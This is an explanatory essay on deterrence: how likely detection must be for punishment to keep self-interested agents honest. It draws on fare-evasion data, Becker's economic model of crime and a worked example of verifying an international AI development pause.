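# Detection, punishment and rational cooperation: how likely wrongdoing must be to be caught, and why near-certainty is hard to reach

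## The argument that only the risk of being caught keeps self-interested agents honest

The enforcement argument is that self-interest alone sustains good behaviour only where others catch and punish wrongdoing often enough that wrongdoers can expect to lose by it. In stronger versions, "often enough" usually means almost always. Philosophers have argued over the idea since Plato told the story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, and economists have worked with a mathematical version since Gary Becker published his model of crime and punishment in 1968. The argument also bears on how much a legislator, a firm or a transport company should spend on inspection, and how much it can leave to conscience.

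### Buying a ticket, or not

In Vienna, a single ticket costs €3.20 under the 2026 tariff, and a passenger caught without one pays €135, according to Vienna.at. For a traveller who cares only about her money, the payoff of an outcome is what it is worth to her in euros. Buying the ticket always has a payoff of minus €3.20. Dodging the fare has a payoff of zero if no inspector comes and minus €135 if one does.

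She does not know which it will be, so she compares expected payoffs by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If inspectors check one trip in a hundred, dodging costs her €1.35 on average, so she rides without a ticket. If they check one trip in twenty, it costs her €6.75, so she buys one. The two options break even at €3.20 / €135, or about 2.4%. This is her threshold probability, the lowest detection probability at which wrongdoing is no better for her than complying. Detection probability here means the chance that someone notices a wrongful act, traces it to the person who did it and punishes them.

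A self-interested agent, in this sense, picks whatever gives it the highest expected payoff. It attaches no value to keeping rules as such, so a self-interested traveller would not pay her fare just because she thought she ought to. The payoff need not be money. If she dreads a scene with an inspector, she has more to lose than €135, and a lower chance of being caught is enough to make her pay.

Real inspection rates can be well below 2.4%. The Brussels transport operator STIB checked nearly 1.9 million passengers in 2025, a record, according to the local broadcaster BX1's *Près de deux millions de contrôles de la Stib effectués en 2025*. BX1's *Rapport annuel de la Stib* puts the year's total at 396.1 million trips, so inspectors checked about one trip in 208, or 0.5%. The standard fine is €107, so the expected fine for riding without paying is about 51 cents. The fine doubles for someone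 already fined in the past 24 months, which raises the expected fine to only about a euro.

About 94% of the passengers checked had a valid ticket, though on those numbers one might expect nearly everybody to dodge. Pure self-interest may explain part of this. Passes account for four out of five validations on the network, according to The Brussels Times' *Almost all young Brussels residents own STIB travel pass*, and some young people pay only €12 a year for theirs. At 51 cents a ride, the expected fines exceed the price of that pass after about two dozen trips. It is harder to explain in this way why adults on full fare pay.

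Penalties that rise with each offence make habitual fare evasion less profitable. In Switzerland the fine is CHF 100 for a first offence, 140 for a second and 170 for a third, plus CHF 10 each time for the unpaid fare. A passenger who would otherwise spend CHF 100 a month saves 400 over four months. Two fines in that time cost 260 and a third brings the total to 440, so evasion saves money for anyone caught fewer than three times, according to Le News' *Continued rise in number of fare evaders caught on Swiss public transport* (2026). A careful dodger also has to consider that being caught three times within two years can lead to a criminal complaint.

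### When cheating is the best reply

The traveller faces an operator whose rules are fixed, but in many dealings both sides can cheat. The standard model of such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tested a game of this kind on colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners tempted to confess against each other.

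The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a milder example with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, and would be glad to have both. In the table, Bill's payoff comes first.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
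|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by giving and 4 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better for him either way, so he doesn't need to know anything about Rose to decide. She reasons the same way, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, when an honest swap would have given them 3 each. Any numbers lead to the same outcome as long as cheating an honest partner beats mutual honesty, mutual honesty beats mutual cheating, and mutual cheating beats being the only honest one.

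All this assumes that cheating has no consequences, because Bill and Rose never meet again, nobody hears about it and nobody fines them. Now suppose an outsider fines people who cheat. Keeping the cap gains Bill exactly 1, whatever Rose does. A fine worth 2 cancels that gain if he is fined half the times he cheats. A fine worth 1.05 cancels it only if he is fined about 95% of the time. A fine worth less than 1 can't cancel it, even if he is fined every time.

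Fare-dodging is a version of the same game with many players. Fares cover about a quarter of STIB's operating budget, so if every passenger dodged, they would lose part of the service. But one passenger's fare makes no visible difference to the service, so each does best by dodging while everyone else pays.

### The argument, premise by premise

The enforcement argument can now be set out in full. Lines 4 and 7 are conclusions; the other five are premises.

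1. The agent is self-interested: it picks whatever gives it the highest expected payoff and attaches no value to keeping rules as such.
2. Wrongdoing pays better than compliance if nobody punishes it.
3. The penalty has an upper limit.
4. So the agent complies only if the detection probability reaches some threshold above zero, which depends on the gain from wrongdoing and the size of the penalty.
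5. In many settings that threshold is close to 1.
6. Enforcers rarely achieve detection that reliable.
7. So in those settings self-interest alone does not secure good behaviour.

The argument depends on premise 3, that penalties have a limit. Without one, an enforcer could raise the penalty until even the faintest chance of capture deterred anyone, so the threshold could be as close to zero as the enforcer liked. The Milanese reformer Cesare Beccaria explained in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) why penalties cannot rise without end: "the human frame can suffer only to a certain degree", however enormous the crime. Fines reach a limit sooner, since nobody can pay more than they have. Few dispute that some limit exists, but how far a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of capture before reaching it is an open question. That trade-off is at the centre of Becker's model.

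The other premises are more contested. A large body of research on why people obey counts against premise 1. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), reviews studies in which moral values, social norms and belief in the legitimacy of the authorities all affect compliance, and concludes that legitimacy matters more than fear of punishment. If Tyler is right, premise 1 describes most people poorly, but it can still be a sensible assumption for someone designing rules. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), granted that moral and other pressures often support the law, but thought their force too uncertain to count on. He therefore held that the legislator should provide enough punishment to secure obedience without them.

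Premise 2 fails where cheating itself has bad consequences for the cheater, for example when a partner who feels cheated stops trading. David Gauthier, who made the prisoner's dilemma central to his moral theory, went further and argued that a rational agent has reason to become one that cooperates with other cooperators, even when it would gain more by cheating.

Premise 5 seems the weakest. The Vienna ticket is a counterexample to any general version of it, since the threshold there is 2.4%, not 95%. The threshold is near 1 only when the gain from wrongdoing is close to the worst possible penalty. This might be true of a theft large enough to live on for life, or of an offence by someone with little left to lose. Lines 1 to 4 are close to arithmetic once one accepts the definitions, but the step from "often enough" to "almost always" needs separate evidence in each setting.

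Premise 6 is an empirical claim, and it has exceptions where there is little to monitor. *Effects of Increasing the Certainty of Punishment* (Killias, Scheidegger and Nordenson, 2009) reports a substantial and lasting fall in fare-dodging after Zurich reintroduced ticket checks on virtually all suburban trains running after 9 p.m. Few enforcers can check nearly every train, and fewer can do the equivalent for tax returns or burglaries.

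### Five steps from the act to the punishment

Catching and punishing a wrongdoer takes at least five steps. Someone has to notice the act, recognise it as wrong, trace it to the person who did it, prove it and carry out the punishment. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin similarly describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of apprehension and the chance of conviction given apprehension.

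If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. At 80% a step, that drops to 33%. To reach 95% overall, every step has to work about 99% of the time. The chain is also never more reliable than its worst step, so a weak step can't be offset by improving the others.

Transport companies often fail to collect the fines they issue. Charlotte, in North Carolina, issued 2,018 tickets for fare evasion in 2025 and collected $550, according to WSOC-TV's *Some transit riders not paying fare or fines* (2026). On the buses of King County, which includes Seattle, officers gave 2,186 warnings and eight citations between late May and December 2025, and nobody paid any of the citations. KIRO 7's *New report details fare enforcement on King County Metro* mentions false addresses and riders who gave the address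 of a homeless shelter, so the county also had trouble tracing riders. The county had chosen to be lenient and describes the programme as a way to educate riders, but a self-interested rider would conclude that she could evade the fare with little risk of having to pay a fine.

Brussels does better but still fails to collect much of what it is owed in fines. Its inspectors issued almost 122,000 fines of €107 or more in 2025, worth at least €13 million in total. According to The Brussels Times' *Fare dodgers beware*, the operator collected a little over €7 million. If the 6% rate of ticketless travel among checked passengers holds for the whole network, dodgers took about 24 million free rides that year and paid an average of about 30 cents in fines for each.

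Counting only the final step can also understate what a wrongdoer stands to lose. Nagin points out that people who are arrested may lose friends, standing or a job whatever a court later decides, and that these informal losses can outweigh the formal sentence. For people with a reputation to protect, part of the penalty comes at step three, though riders who give a false address escape that part too.

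### Certainty, severity and speed

Writers on deterrence distinguish between a punishment's certainty (the probability that it follows the offence), its severity (how unpleasant it is) and its speed (how soon it comes). The distinction goes back to Beccaria and Bentham, who drew rather different advice from it.

Bentham held that the certainty, speed and severity of punishment trade off against one another. Punishment has to outweigh the profit of the offence, so the legislator must make up for any lack of certainty or speed with severity. In terms of expected payoff, a €135 fine with a 2.4% chance costs the traveller in Vienna the same as a €1,350 fine with a 0.24% chance. For offences that form a habit, such as counterfeiting, Bentham added that the penalty for the one detected act has to cover the profit of all the undetected ones too, or the practice stays profitable. One penalty may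 then have to cover many offences. Transport for London's *TfL's crackdown on fare evasion sees increased ticket and payment checks* reports that a passenger convicted in February 2026 admitted a further 181 offences and had to pay £2,131 in all. That is less than £12 an offence, and most of it was costs and compensation.

Beccaria argued that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that leaves some hope of escape. He also argued that very severe penalties give offenders a reason to commit new crimes to avoid punishment for the first. Both points concern how people actually respond, but only the second would affect a perfectly calculating agent.

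Modern evidence mostly favours Beccaria. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties jump at 18, when offenders pass from juvenile to adult courts, yet a study of individual crime records found no measurable drop in offending at that age. But certain detection deters only if it leads to something unpleasant. In a randomised trial on people who had not paid court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

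The speed of punishment has had less attention. Beccaria wanted punishment to follow quickly so that people who thought of the crime would immediately think of the penalty. The effect of delay on a self-interested agent depends on the penalty. Such an agent would always rather pay a fine later, but may rationally want to get a prison sentence over with.

### The risk people face and the risk they believe in

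An agent can act only on its own estimate of the risk of being caught, not the actual risk. Bentham noticed this when he wrote that the profit of an offence is more certain than the punishment, or at least "appears so" to the offender. Tyler distinguishes actual from subjective risk and reports that the gap between them is often large.

*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) used survey answers from 1,500 people in 54 urban counties to test only whether perceived risks ranked in the same order as actual ones, which is a much easier standard to meet than getting the numbers right. The rankings differed significantly for the certainty, severity and speed of punishment.

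Enforcers can benefit from the gap for a while, because people who overestimate the risk will comply at detection rates far below their real threshold. Tyler cites a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, but returned to their earlier level once drivers realised that the chance of being stopped was low even during the crackdown. An enforcer does not get even this temporary benefit with an agent that estimates risks accurately, so the actual detection probability has to meet the threshold in line 4.

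Some agents find out the risk of being caught before they act. The Brussels Times reports that passengers in Brussels use Facebook groups and online tools to share the live location of ticket inspectors. The network averages one check in 208 trips, but a passenger who looks before boarding faces almost no risk on most trams and a high risk on a few, which she can let go by.

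## How likely punishment must be to deter a single act

A self-interested agent considering a single wrongful act compares three payoffs: C for complying, T for wrongdoing that goes unpunished, and R for wrongdoing that is punished. The agent is tempted only if T is higher than C.

If the detection probability is p, a wrongdoer gets R with probability p and T the rest of the time. Wrongdoing does not pay when this gamble is worth no more than compliance:

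pR + (1 − p)T ≤ C

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. It is easier to understand in terms of what the agent could gain or lose compared with complying. The gain G is T − C and the loss L is C − R. These add up to T − R, so the threshold is G/(G + L). For the traveller in Vienna, G is €3.20 and L is €131.80 (the €135 fine less the fare), which gives the 2.4% found earlier.

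Only the ratio of gain to loss matters.

| Gain G | Loss L | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |

Near-certain detection is therefore necessary only when the gain is much larger than the possible loss. The threshold reaches 95% only when the gain is 19 times the loss.

Offences like that exist, and some of them are small. A thief who only has to hand back what he stole loses nothing if caught, so L is zero and the threshold is 100%. Any chance of escaping then makes theft worthwhile on average. If he can keep part of the loot even when caught, no detection probability will deter him.

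How likely punishment must be to deter an act depends heavily on whether offenders keep their gains when caught. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give another form of the same rule, in which a person offends if the gain g exceeds the expected fine pf. They assume that the offender keeps the gain. Someone who steals $1,000 and is fined $1,000 then breaks even when caught, so the threshold probability of punishment is 100%. If the court also takes back the $1,000, he ends up $1,000 worse off than an honest person, and the threshold drops to 50%.

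Ordinary penalties can put the threshold almost anywhere. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) gives the example of a driver who can pay €3 to park or risk a €20 fine. The threshold is 15%, so if wardens catch one illegal parker in ten, the driver does better not to pay. The threshold for tax evasion is much higher. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the usual American civil penalty for underpaying income tax is about 20% of the missing amount. Someone who hides a dollar of tax gains a dollar if nobody notices, and loses 20 cents if the tax authority finds it and collects both the dollar and the penalty. The threshold is therefore 1/1.20, or 83%, but the authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. (Criminal penalties for fraud would lower the threshold for serious evaders.) The threshold is this high only because the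 penalty is so low, and a penalty of four times the missing tax would lower it to 20%.

### Becker's case for rare detection and heavy penalties

If heavier penalties lower the threshold, and detection is expensive, it is natural to ask why anyone should pay for much detection at all. Gary Becker came to the question while looking for somewhere to park. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his Nobel lecture, recalls driving to Columbia University in the 1960s, late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the cost of a parking lot against the chance and size of a ticket, and left the car on the street. On the walk to the examination room it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation about drivers like him. His first question to the student was to work out the best behaviour for both sides, which he had not yet done himself. (He did not get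 a ticket.)

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article, treats enforcement as a problem of keeping the total cost of crime down. That total is the harm done by offences, less what the offenders gain, plus the cost of catching and convicting people and the cost of the punishments. The last item is bpfO, where O is the number of offences, p is the share that end in conviction, f is the penalty as the offender feels it, and b converts the offender's loss into the loss to society as a whole. For a fine, b is about zero, because the treasury receives what the offender pays. For prison it is above 1, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

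If deterrence were the only aim, the state could push p close to 1, set f above the gain, and reduce crime almost as much as it wanted. But a higher p takes more police, judges and juries, while a higher fine costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give an example: a fine of $10,000 with a 10% chance of detection deters a calculating offender just as well as a fine of $4,000 with a 25% chance, and needs far fewer inspectors. The same reasoning extends to a fine of $100,000 with a 1% chance and one of $1 million with a 0.1% chance. Becker concludes that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is a detection probability as close to zero as possible and a penalty high enough to make up for it.

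This reverses the strong form of the enforcement argument. On Becker's reasoning, self-interested people still need a threat to keep them honest, but the state can almost never carry it out. Spending less on police and courts visibly saves money, and harsher sentences appear to make up for the lower chance of conviction. Becker thought these visible savings helped explain why England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted rather few criminals and punished those few severely.

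Becker also qualified Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe the less certain it is. The rule is right for a legislator who cannot change the probability of detection. A state that sets both the probability and the severity will often raise them together, because a more harmful offence justifies more detectives as well as a longer sentence.

Such a policy deliberately allows some offences. In this kind of model, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, so anyone whose gain exceeds the harm still commits the offence. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) objected to counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, and asked what evidence there was that society valued the pleasure anyone took in murder,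 rape or arson. This dispute affects how many offences a state should try to prevent, but not the threshold for deterring them, because offenders consider their own gains either way.

### What keeps penalties from rising

No legal system goes as far as Becker's reasoning seems to allow, partly because offenders have limited money. If someone owns $2,000 and can gain and keep $1,000 by an offence, no fine can bring the threshold below 50%. Prison makes heavier penalties possible. Polinsky and Shavell think this is one reason states use it for theft and robbery, because at the usual detection rates a sufficient fine would often exceed everything the offender has.

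An enforcer can sometimes avoid this problem by punishing the dangerous act instead of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The firm may be unable to pay $10 million after a spill, but it may well be able to pay a $1 million fine for using the tank, equal to the expected damage. This requires an inspector to find the tank before it ruptures.

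But many penalties are smaller than offenders could afford, so there must be reasons other than limited wealth for keeping them low. Polinsky and Shavell note that most American parking fines were below $50 when they wrote, and that fines for breaking health and safety rules were often tiny compared with the assets of the companies that paid them. Governments could have doubled such fines and spent less on inspection.

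#### Keeping a reason not to do worse

Stigler's reason was that an offender usually has several offences to choose from. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has already committed the assault has no further punishment to fear for killing. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence to deter offenders from going further, an effect Stigler called marginal deterrence.

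Suppose kidnapping already carries the heaviest penalty the state can impose. For a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim, the additional loss L in the threshold formula is then zero, but killing the victim would remove a witness. No detection probability below 100% will deter the killing, and the killing makes detection less likely.

Marginal deterrence requires the state to hold the penalty for kidnapping below the maximum, to leave room for a heavier penalty for murder. As a result, some people it might have deterred from kidnapping will go ahead. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the police can also widen the gap in expected punishment by putting more effort into finding kidnappers who kill than into finding those who do not.

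There is another reason to spend more enforcement effort on large offences. Stigler points out that a criminal who offends often is likely to be caught eventually. With a 10% risk of conviction each time, the chance of at least one conviction in ten offences is 65%. This gives thieves a reason to prefer one large theft to ten small ones, unless the risk or the penalty grows with the amount stolen.

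Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, tested the idea using a representative sample of American prison inmates and 50 years of data on state policies. Inmates' crimes tended to be less serious in states where penalties rose more steeply with the seriousness of the crime. Stigler would have predicted this, but it is an association among people who had been caught, and states where penalties rise more steeply may differ in other ways.

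#### Proportion, and people who refuse to convict

Many people also think that a punishment should be in proportion to the offence, even if a heavier one would deter better, and Becker's scheme is hard to reconcile with that view. At a detection probability of 0.1%, one fare-dodger in a thousand would face a ruinous punishment while the other 999 went unpunished. Becker acknowledged that if society objects to treating caught and uncaught offenders so differently, this also counts against the scheme and can outweigh the savings on police.

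Proportionate punishment also has an economic justification. The same police officer may notice people littering, speeding and running red lights. The state has to pay for enough officers to deter the worst of these offences, for which the penalty may already be as high as it can go. Polinsky and Shavell argue that because these officers also catch people who commit minor offences, a modest fine is enough to deter them.

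Very heavy penalties can also lower the detection probability. Becker credits the economist Evsey Domar with observing that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme, which weakens one of the five steps from act to punishment. Offenders also have more reason to conceal the act when they stand to lose more. Becker's trade-off works smoothly only if the enforcer can raise the penalty without changing the detection probability, and both effects make that harder.

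#### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

Stigler observed that an enforcement agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent people it charged and convicted. Besides being unjust, punishing innocent people would weaken deterrence, because people gain less from obeying a law if they may be punished anyway.

Polinsky and Shavell put this into a formula. Suppose the police stop drivers at random and test their breath. Let f be the fine, p the chance of being stopped, a the chance that a drunk driver passes the test and c the chance that a sober driver wrongly fails it. A drunk driver then faces an expected fine of p(1 − a)f, and a sober driver one of pcf. The difference between them, (1 − a − c)pf, is the deterrent to drinking. If a is 20% and c is 10%, the deterrent is only 70% of what it would be with a perfect test, so the police must stop about 14% of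 drivers to achieve what a perfect test would achieve with 10%.

A heavier fine could restore the lost deterrence, but it would also fall on sober drivers, who usually far outnumber drunk ones. Block and Sidak argue in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake competitive or efficient conduct for collusion. They conclude that, because of such errors, threatening price fixers with exorbitant penalties that are very unlikely to be enforced is not the best policy.

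#### How offenders feel about risk

The $4,000 and $10,000 fines are equivalent only for people who are risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. A risk-averse person would rather pay $1,000 for certain than face a 10% chance of paying $10,000, so rare heavy fines deter him with even less spending on enforcement. For Becker, this strengthened the case for a very low detection probability. Polinsky and Shavell add that exposing people to a risk they dread itself harms them, so a smaller fine with more frequent detection can be the better policy.

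Prison may work the other way. The first year can be the worst, because of shock and stigma, and people tend to give less weight to years that are further off. Suppose each year in prison counts for 10% less than the one before it. A ten-year sentence then feels only about 6.5 times as bad as a one-year sentence. A 50% chance of one year and a 5% chance of ten years both average half a year, but the second threat feels only about two-thirds as bad as the first.

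Becker reasoned that if certainty deters more than severity, as is commonly believed, then offenders on balance like risk. In that case, his own model no longer supports extremely rare detection, and the best policy combines a moderate penalty with a moderate chance of capture. He repeated this warning in his Nobel lecture and added that many people would not commit a profitable crime even if they were in no danger of detection.

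### A bad bet can still succeed

Whatever the penalty, a detection probability at the threshold makes wrongdoing unattractive but doesn't ensure that an attempt would fail. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works through an example in which the difference between deterring an attempt and ensuring its failure is large. Two rival states agree to pause the development of the most advanced AI, but each could gain by secretly continuing. The penalty for cheating is that the other state finds out and resumes development too, so the cheat faces a race instead of gaining a head start.

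Gan assumes that each state values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, and that the two would share control equally unless one of them got away with cheating. Each outcome also has a chance of catastrophe and a cost. If both states keep to the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the cost is 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one state cheats and its rival doesn't respond, the cheating state gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. If the rival finds out in time and a race follows, the cheating state gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

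Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it does not, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. With these payoffs, an inspection system that catches only one breach in three would make cheating a bad bet. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values put on survival and control.

A 32% chance of being caught would be a poor guarantee, because a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. That doesn't matter if both governments are self-interested and have exactly these payoffs, because neither will try. But each government can only estimate what the other stands to gain. If successful cheating is worth 4.0 to the rival rather than 3.2, the threshold is 50%, so a 32% chance of being caught no longer deters it, and most of its attempts will succeed.

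Deterrence is the right standard for an enforcer who can tolerate an occasional breach, such as a tram operator. Where a single successful breach would be disastrous, the other parties need assurance that the chance of a successful undetected breach is below a level they can tolerate. That level depends on the harm they would suffer, while the deterrence threshold depends on what the cheat would gain and lose. If they can tolerate no more than a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, they need 95% detection, even though 32% is enough to deter.

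This supports the demand for near-certain detection better than premise 5 of the enforcement argument, which says that the threshold itself is often close to 1. People can need near-certainty because of the harm they would suffer, even when the would-be cheat has little to gain.

### Detection that comes too late

The rivals in Gan's AI race must also detect cheating in time. A fine for travelling without a ticket hurts about as much next month as it does today, but a response to cheating in an AI race works only while the other side can still catch up or stay ahead. Gan calls this period the response window. In the baseline example, the state that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to overtake its paused rival, so discovery penalises it only if the rival finds out and resumes its own work within those 12 months.

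For the same reason, the threat to respond has to be believable. In the example, a state that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it will race. If waiting were the better choice, the cheat would get 3.2 whether or not anyone found out, so R would equal T and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

Older arms control agreements raised the same problem. Gan cites a 1989 American government assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much any cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

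To include time in the calculation, suppose that monitoring uncovers an ongoing breach at an average rate of m findings a month. The probability of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383. For a 12-month window, m is about 0.032, so an ongoing breach has roughly a 3% chance of being discovered each month. The average wait for a finding is 31 months, far longer than the window. If the same monitoring continued through a three-year pause, it would uncover about 68% of breaches that began on the first day, but only 32% within the 12-month window. An inspectorate that reported how many breaches it eventually found would therefore appear twice as effective as it was.

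Assurance, which means keeping the chance that a breach succeeds below a tolerated level β, requires a monitoring rate of at least ln(1/β)/w. For a β of 5% and a 12-month window, that is 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the rate needed for deterrence.

### What each side is willing to pay

Monitoring costs money, which in Gan's example lowers each state's payoff by 27 units for every finding per month that the system can deliver. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each state and having no agreement is worth 1.0, so neither will give up more than 1.5 for monitoring. That limits the rate to at most 0.056 findings per month.

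That is more than enough to deter a breach at first, when only 0.032 is needed. But even if both states spent everything they gain from cooperating, a breach would still have about a 51% chance of going unnoticed for 12 months. Two rational states in this example can therefore afford deterrence but not assurance, because reducing that chance to 5% would cost each of them about 6.7, more than four times what the agreement is worth to them.

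Deterrence also becomes harder as the pause goes on. Both states stop improving their AI but continue to build computing capacity, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The response window therefore shrinks, even though the visible gap between the two states stays the same. The table gives Gan's results.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring |
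|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The threshold probability is 32% in every row, but reaching it costs more as the inspectors have less time. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months, the states would be better off with no agreement, which is worth 1.0 to each of them. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would want to pay for the inspections.

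A fixed standard for inspectors can fail in the same way. A promise to find any breach within a year is adequate on the first day. But a state that starts cheating in month 12 needs only 8.61 months to overtake, so inspectors could find the breach after ten months, within the promised year, and still be too late.

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A two-month delay between discovering a breach and responding to it brings the date forward to month 10.9. Gan also holds the window for detecting cheating by the leading state at 12 months throughout. If the lagging state had as much computing capacity as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost.

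Whether monitoring can deter a breach also depends on the chances of catastrophe. Gan also works out the example with the much higher risks used in the rest of the paper, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, the leading state would rather do nothing about a breach than race, so its threat to race isn't believable and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

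The value of the penalty also depends on Gan's assumption that being overtaken is a decisive defeat for the paused state. In the baseline scenario, however, a leader that waited out the full 36 months and then resumed would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. If all that mattered was who reached that level first, the state that was behind would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and there would be much less to deter.

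Adequate monitoring makes it possible for the agreement to hold, but does not ensure that it will come about. If each state expects the other to race, its best reply is to race too, so mutual racing is a stable outcome, as is mutual compliance.

The states can also make the agreement last longer without more inspections or harsher threats. Gan considers an agreement that commits both states to the same safety research during the pause. This lowers the risk of catastrophe as long as both comply, and raises the payoff of compliance from 2.5 to about 2.6. The threshold falls from 32% to about 27%, each state is willing to pay more for monitoring, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Under any rule, the more people gain from complying, the less often an enforcer has to catch violators.

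## Repeated dealings, lost trust and unreliable evidence

In Gan's example, the state that cheats is punished by losing the other state's cooperation, not by a fine. Many ordinary dealings work the same way. A supplier who delivers bad goods loses the customer, and someone who never repays loans stops getting them. If future cooperation is worth enough, losing it can take the place of a fine.

### What the future is worth

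Suppose two people deal with each other in weekly rounds. An honest round is worth 1 to each of them, and a round without dealings is worth 0. Cheating an honest partner is worth 1 + g to the cheater, where g is the one-off gain. Let q be the probability that cheating is detected, and suppose that detection ends cooperation for good.

The discount factor d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that each person gives to the next round relative to the present one. A low d can mean that people are impatient or that the relationship may end soon. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, d is 0.9 even for a perfectly patient person.

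All the future rounds together are worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). A cheat gains g now and loses this future with probability q. Cheating therefore does not pay when q × d/(1 − d) is at least g, or

q ≥ g(1 − d)/d

If g is 1, cheating doubles the payoff of a round. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth nine honest rounds, so the threshold probability of detection is 1/9, or about 11%. At 0.5, the future is worth one honest round, so losing it cancels the gain only if detection is certain.

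| Discount factor | Value of future cooperation | Threshold if g = 0.5 | Threshold if g = 1 | Threshold if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 100% | none is enough |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |

Bill and Rose, the owners of the two caps, fall in the g = 0.5 column because keeping a cap gained each of them half as much as an honest swap did. If they had something to swap every week and each always noticed when the other cheated, a discount factor of one third would be enough to keep them honest.

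People who meet less often have less to lose. If g is 1, d is 0.9 and someone finds a partner only every other round, the threshold doubles to 22%. *Covenants and reputations*, by the philosopher Vanderschraaf (2007), proves a version of the rule for a community whose members change partners. In the model, an announcement exposes each cheat to everyone with probability q, and nobody deals with that person again. If no announcement comes, even the victim keeps cooperating with the cheat, because the others might mistake a refusal for an offence.

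### The folk theorem and its limits

The formula is a special case of what game theorists call the folk theorem, because it was common knowledge among them before anyone published it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Roughly, the theorem is that if players are patient enough and see everything the others do, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than they could secure if all the others turned against them.

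Honest cooperation is one such pattern, but so are many worse ones. Suppose that g is 1 and that being cheated costs the victim 2. Two people could settle into a routine in which one cheats the other every fourth round. The victim then averages 0.25 a round and the cheat 1.25. If any departure from the routine ends all dealings, the victim does better to accept the cheating, and the routine is an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9.

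Universal cheating is also an equilibrium, like mutual racing in Gan's example. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) concludes that the theory loses much of its power to predict what people will do because it allows so many equilibria. Vanderschraaf draws the same lesson for philosophy: "Rationality alone does not explain reciprocal cooperation."

The threat to stop cooperating must also be believable, as in Gan's example. If partners always resumed cooperating after one of them cheated, because both would gain by it, the cheater would lose nothing.

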